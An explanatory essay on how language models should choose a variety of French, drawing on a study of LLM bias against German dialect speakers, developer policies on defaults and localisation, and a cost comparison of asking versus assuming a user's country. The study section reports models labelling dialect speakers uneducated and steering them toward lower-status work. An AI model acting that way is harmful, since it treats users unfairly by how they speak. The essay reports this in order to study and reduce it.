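Telling a model that someone speaks a dialect can change how it judges that person. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. They presented each model with two writers, one of standard German and one of a dialect. In some prompts they named the dialect, and in others they only showed a passage by each writer. The passages came from 350 Wikipedia articles in dialect and standard German versions of the same texts.

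In the association task, the model had to assign ten adjectives, such as "scholarly" or "illiterate", to one writer or the other. The researchers then calculated a bias score:

bias = D + S − 1

D is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, and S is the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit its opposite. If the dialect writer gets four adjectives for "uneducated" and one for "educated", and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time.

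Of the 120 results, covering six traits, ten models and two ways of presenting the writers, all but seven showed a significant bias. When the prompt named the dialect, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 for "uneducated".

In the decision task, the model wrote short profiles of both people and then recommended, for example, which should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers. All but three of the 120 results showed significant bias. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 on education when the prompt named the dialect, which means it chose the stereotypical option about 96 times in 100.

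Naming the dialect usually produced stronger bias than showing a sample of it, as in 70% of the significant differences in the association task and 88% in the decision task. Earlier research on other groups had found the opposite, that models showed less prejudice when a prompt mentioned the group openly. Larger models were also generally more biased than smaller ones from the same family, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

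Bui and colleagues tested whether the models were simply reacting to apparent mistakes in the text. They corrupted about half of the words in standard German passages and found that, for nearly all the traits, the models were still more biased against real dialect than against the corrupted text. Prejudice against dialect therefore explains the results better than a reaction to errors does.

The test does exaggerate the contrast, because the model has to give different jobs to two people presented side by side, whereas an ordinary chat involves only one user. The label is also unusual, since people seldom write in these dialects. The study compares dialects with a standard, so it can't show whether "Swiss French" or "Quebec French" would have the same effect as "Bavarian dialect". The closest French equivalents are probably Nouchi, popular Ivorian French and working-class Montreal speech.

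Even so, the result is a good reason to be careful with hidden notes about users. If a note says "The user speaks popular Ivorian French", the model might respond with simpler explanations or less ambitious career advice. An instruction such as "Use the Ivorian exam system and accept local vocabulary" specifies the useful changes without labeling the person. A developer could test for harm by sending the same questions with and without the note and comparing the quality of the answers.

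### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on defaults, and these rules are easier to apply to tone than to national norms. OpenAI's main document, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when the user or developer hasn't stated a preference. Tone and style can change in response to hints, but truthfulness and objectivity can change only on explicit instruction.

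This distinction works well for French. A user who writes *septante* has given enough of a hint for the model to use the word in its reply, but has not asked for a different account of history.

OpenAI's localisation policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), set a similar limit on national versions of ChatGPT. The wording and tone of answers can vary by country, but not "the substance or balance of facts". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, it must state in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI was testing this approach in Estonia with a version of ChatGPT for students that includes the local curriculum.

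The rule helps protect against a government that wants its own version of events, but it is less clear about which facts to select. A history pupil in Dakar and one in Paris may both ask about the colonial period, but their teachers will expect different events and people in the essay. Choosing different facts for each pupil changes the "balance" in one sense, but a local curriculum may require it. A sensible reading would let the model select facts to fit the syllabus but forbid it to deny or hide anything the pupil asks about.

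OpenAI also wants local versions to reflect "cultural norms and values", which it doesn't define. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* reports, citing the news site Semafor, that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi firm G42 on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would speak the local Arabic dialect and restrict content in line with Emirati law and values. Anyone who wanted the dialect would get the restrictions too. French speakers should be able to choose local wording without also choosing their government's opinions.

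Anthropic has Claude reply in the user's language by default. Its constitution for Claude includes an example in which a business tells Claude to use only formal English and a user then writes in French. If the context doesn't show whether the business wanted English or just formality, Claude might answer formally in both languages. The example treats French as a single language, so it leaves open whether the formal French should suit readers in Paris or Montreal.

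Two other parts of the constitution are more helpful here. Anthropic tells Claude to "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity", but also warns against unnecessary questions in simple tasks. It also suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, because Claude's choice of answer works like a policy for all of them. On political and religious subjects, Anthropic acknowledges that ideas of what is appropriate can vary between regions and cultures, and asks for balanced information.

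None of these rules is culturally neutral. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, observes that particular groups write such documents, so a model trained on them may adopt those groups' perspective. Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral". Writing the rules down at least lets a reader in Dakar object to a particular sentence, which nobody can do with a preference hidden in the training text.

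### Five defaults in four situations

A developer has several options, none of which works everywhere. The model could default to metropolitan French, aim for a neutral French that avoids regional words, mirror the user's own French, ask where the user is, or answer and state what it has assumed.

| Default | School essay, Dakar | Official letter, Montreal | Casual chat, Abidjan | Legal question, no country given |
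|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan French | Expected grammar, but local words may count as errors | Some wrong terms | Clear but distant | Wrong law for many users |
| Neutral French | Acceptable but bland | Often works with careful wording | Clear but distant | Too vague to act on |
| Mirroring the user | Copies mistakes as well as local words | Good if the user's draft is good | Friendly, or a caricature | Settles only the wording |
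| Asking | Useful for the exam or syllabus | Useful if the recipient is unclear | Tiresome | Best when a mistake is costly |
| Stating the assumption | Lets the pupil correct it | Useful for official terms | Out of place | Good when a mistake is easy to fix |

Metropolitan French is a better choice for the pupil's essay in Dakar than its history might suggest, because the teacher probably expects the school norm. The risks are in the corrections and the content. An essay on city life could be grammatically perfect but take every example from Paris. According to a remark quoted in *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, people in Senegal are likely to see a model's content through "French language and the lens of colonial history".

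Mirroring would be worse, since a pupil who makes an agreement error wants the model to fix it. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* makes a better proposal, that correction tools should distinguish errors from words that are out of place. The model could correct the agreement, leave *essencerie* alone, and mention that people in France would say *station-service*.

In the Montreal letter, the writer can keep to neutral French by giving a time to avoid the ambiguity of *dîner*, writing seventy in figures, and using *courriel*, which is the official term in both France and Quebec. But a neutral option isn't always available, and a developer who picks the most widely known word each time will usually pick the one from France, so neutral French can easily become metropolitan French. An official in Quebec must also use the province's standardised terms, so here the model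 should follow Quebec's norm as soon as it knows who is writing, and look up the terms if it can.

In the casual chat in Abidjan, asking about the user's country would interrupt the conversation for little benefit. The model should understand Nouchi and answer in relaxed everyday French, keeping the local words the user has introduced. It could use more Nouchi if the user asked. This partial mirroring is safer than full imitation, which annotators found unnatural in some English dialects. People in Abidjan may enjoy a model that jokes in Nouchi more than the Scottish annotator enjoyed *youse*, so a developer should still check the approach with them.

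The legal question needs the most caution. Suppose someone asks in French how much notice they must give to leave a rented flat. In France, the notice period for an unfurnished flat is usually three months, or one month in areas with a housing shortage. In Quebec, a tenant with a one-year lease must normally give notice three to six months before it ends, or the lease renews. A tenant in Montreal who followed the French rule could owe another year's rent.

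Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 users helps to compare assuming a country with asking the user. Let p be the share of users who live in the country the model would assume, W the harm of a wrong answer, and q the nuisance of a question. The average harm per user is (1 − p) × W if the model assumes without asking, and q if it asks. The figures below are invented, with q set at 1.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 users live in France, and a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as asking a question. Assuming France would be wrong for 40% of users, so its average harm is 0.4 × 20 = 8 times that of asking, and the model should ask. For a choice of words in a chat, a mistake might do only twice as much harm as a question. Assuming France then does 0.8 times as much harm as asking, so the model should answer without asking.

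Now suppose the model answers for France but says so clearly. If three-quarters of the users elsewhere notice and correct it, at a cost of 1 each, the average cost is:

0.4 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20) = 2.3

Stating the assumption is much better than assuming silently but still worse than asking. The order changes if 960 of the 1,000 users live in France. The loss from asking is still 1, but the loss from assuming silently falls to 0.8 and the loss from stating the assumption falls to about 0.2.

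With 960 users in France and 40 elsewhere, silently assuming France looks slightly better on average than asking, but it is unfair to the 40, who would get the wrong law every time. These users, in Quebec, Belgium or Senegal, are the ones the model already serves least well. A developer who cared about them would never let the model silently assume a country's law, however large the majority. When the model doesn't know the user's country, it should at least name the country whose law it describes, and it should ask first when a mistake could cost someone a year's rent.
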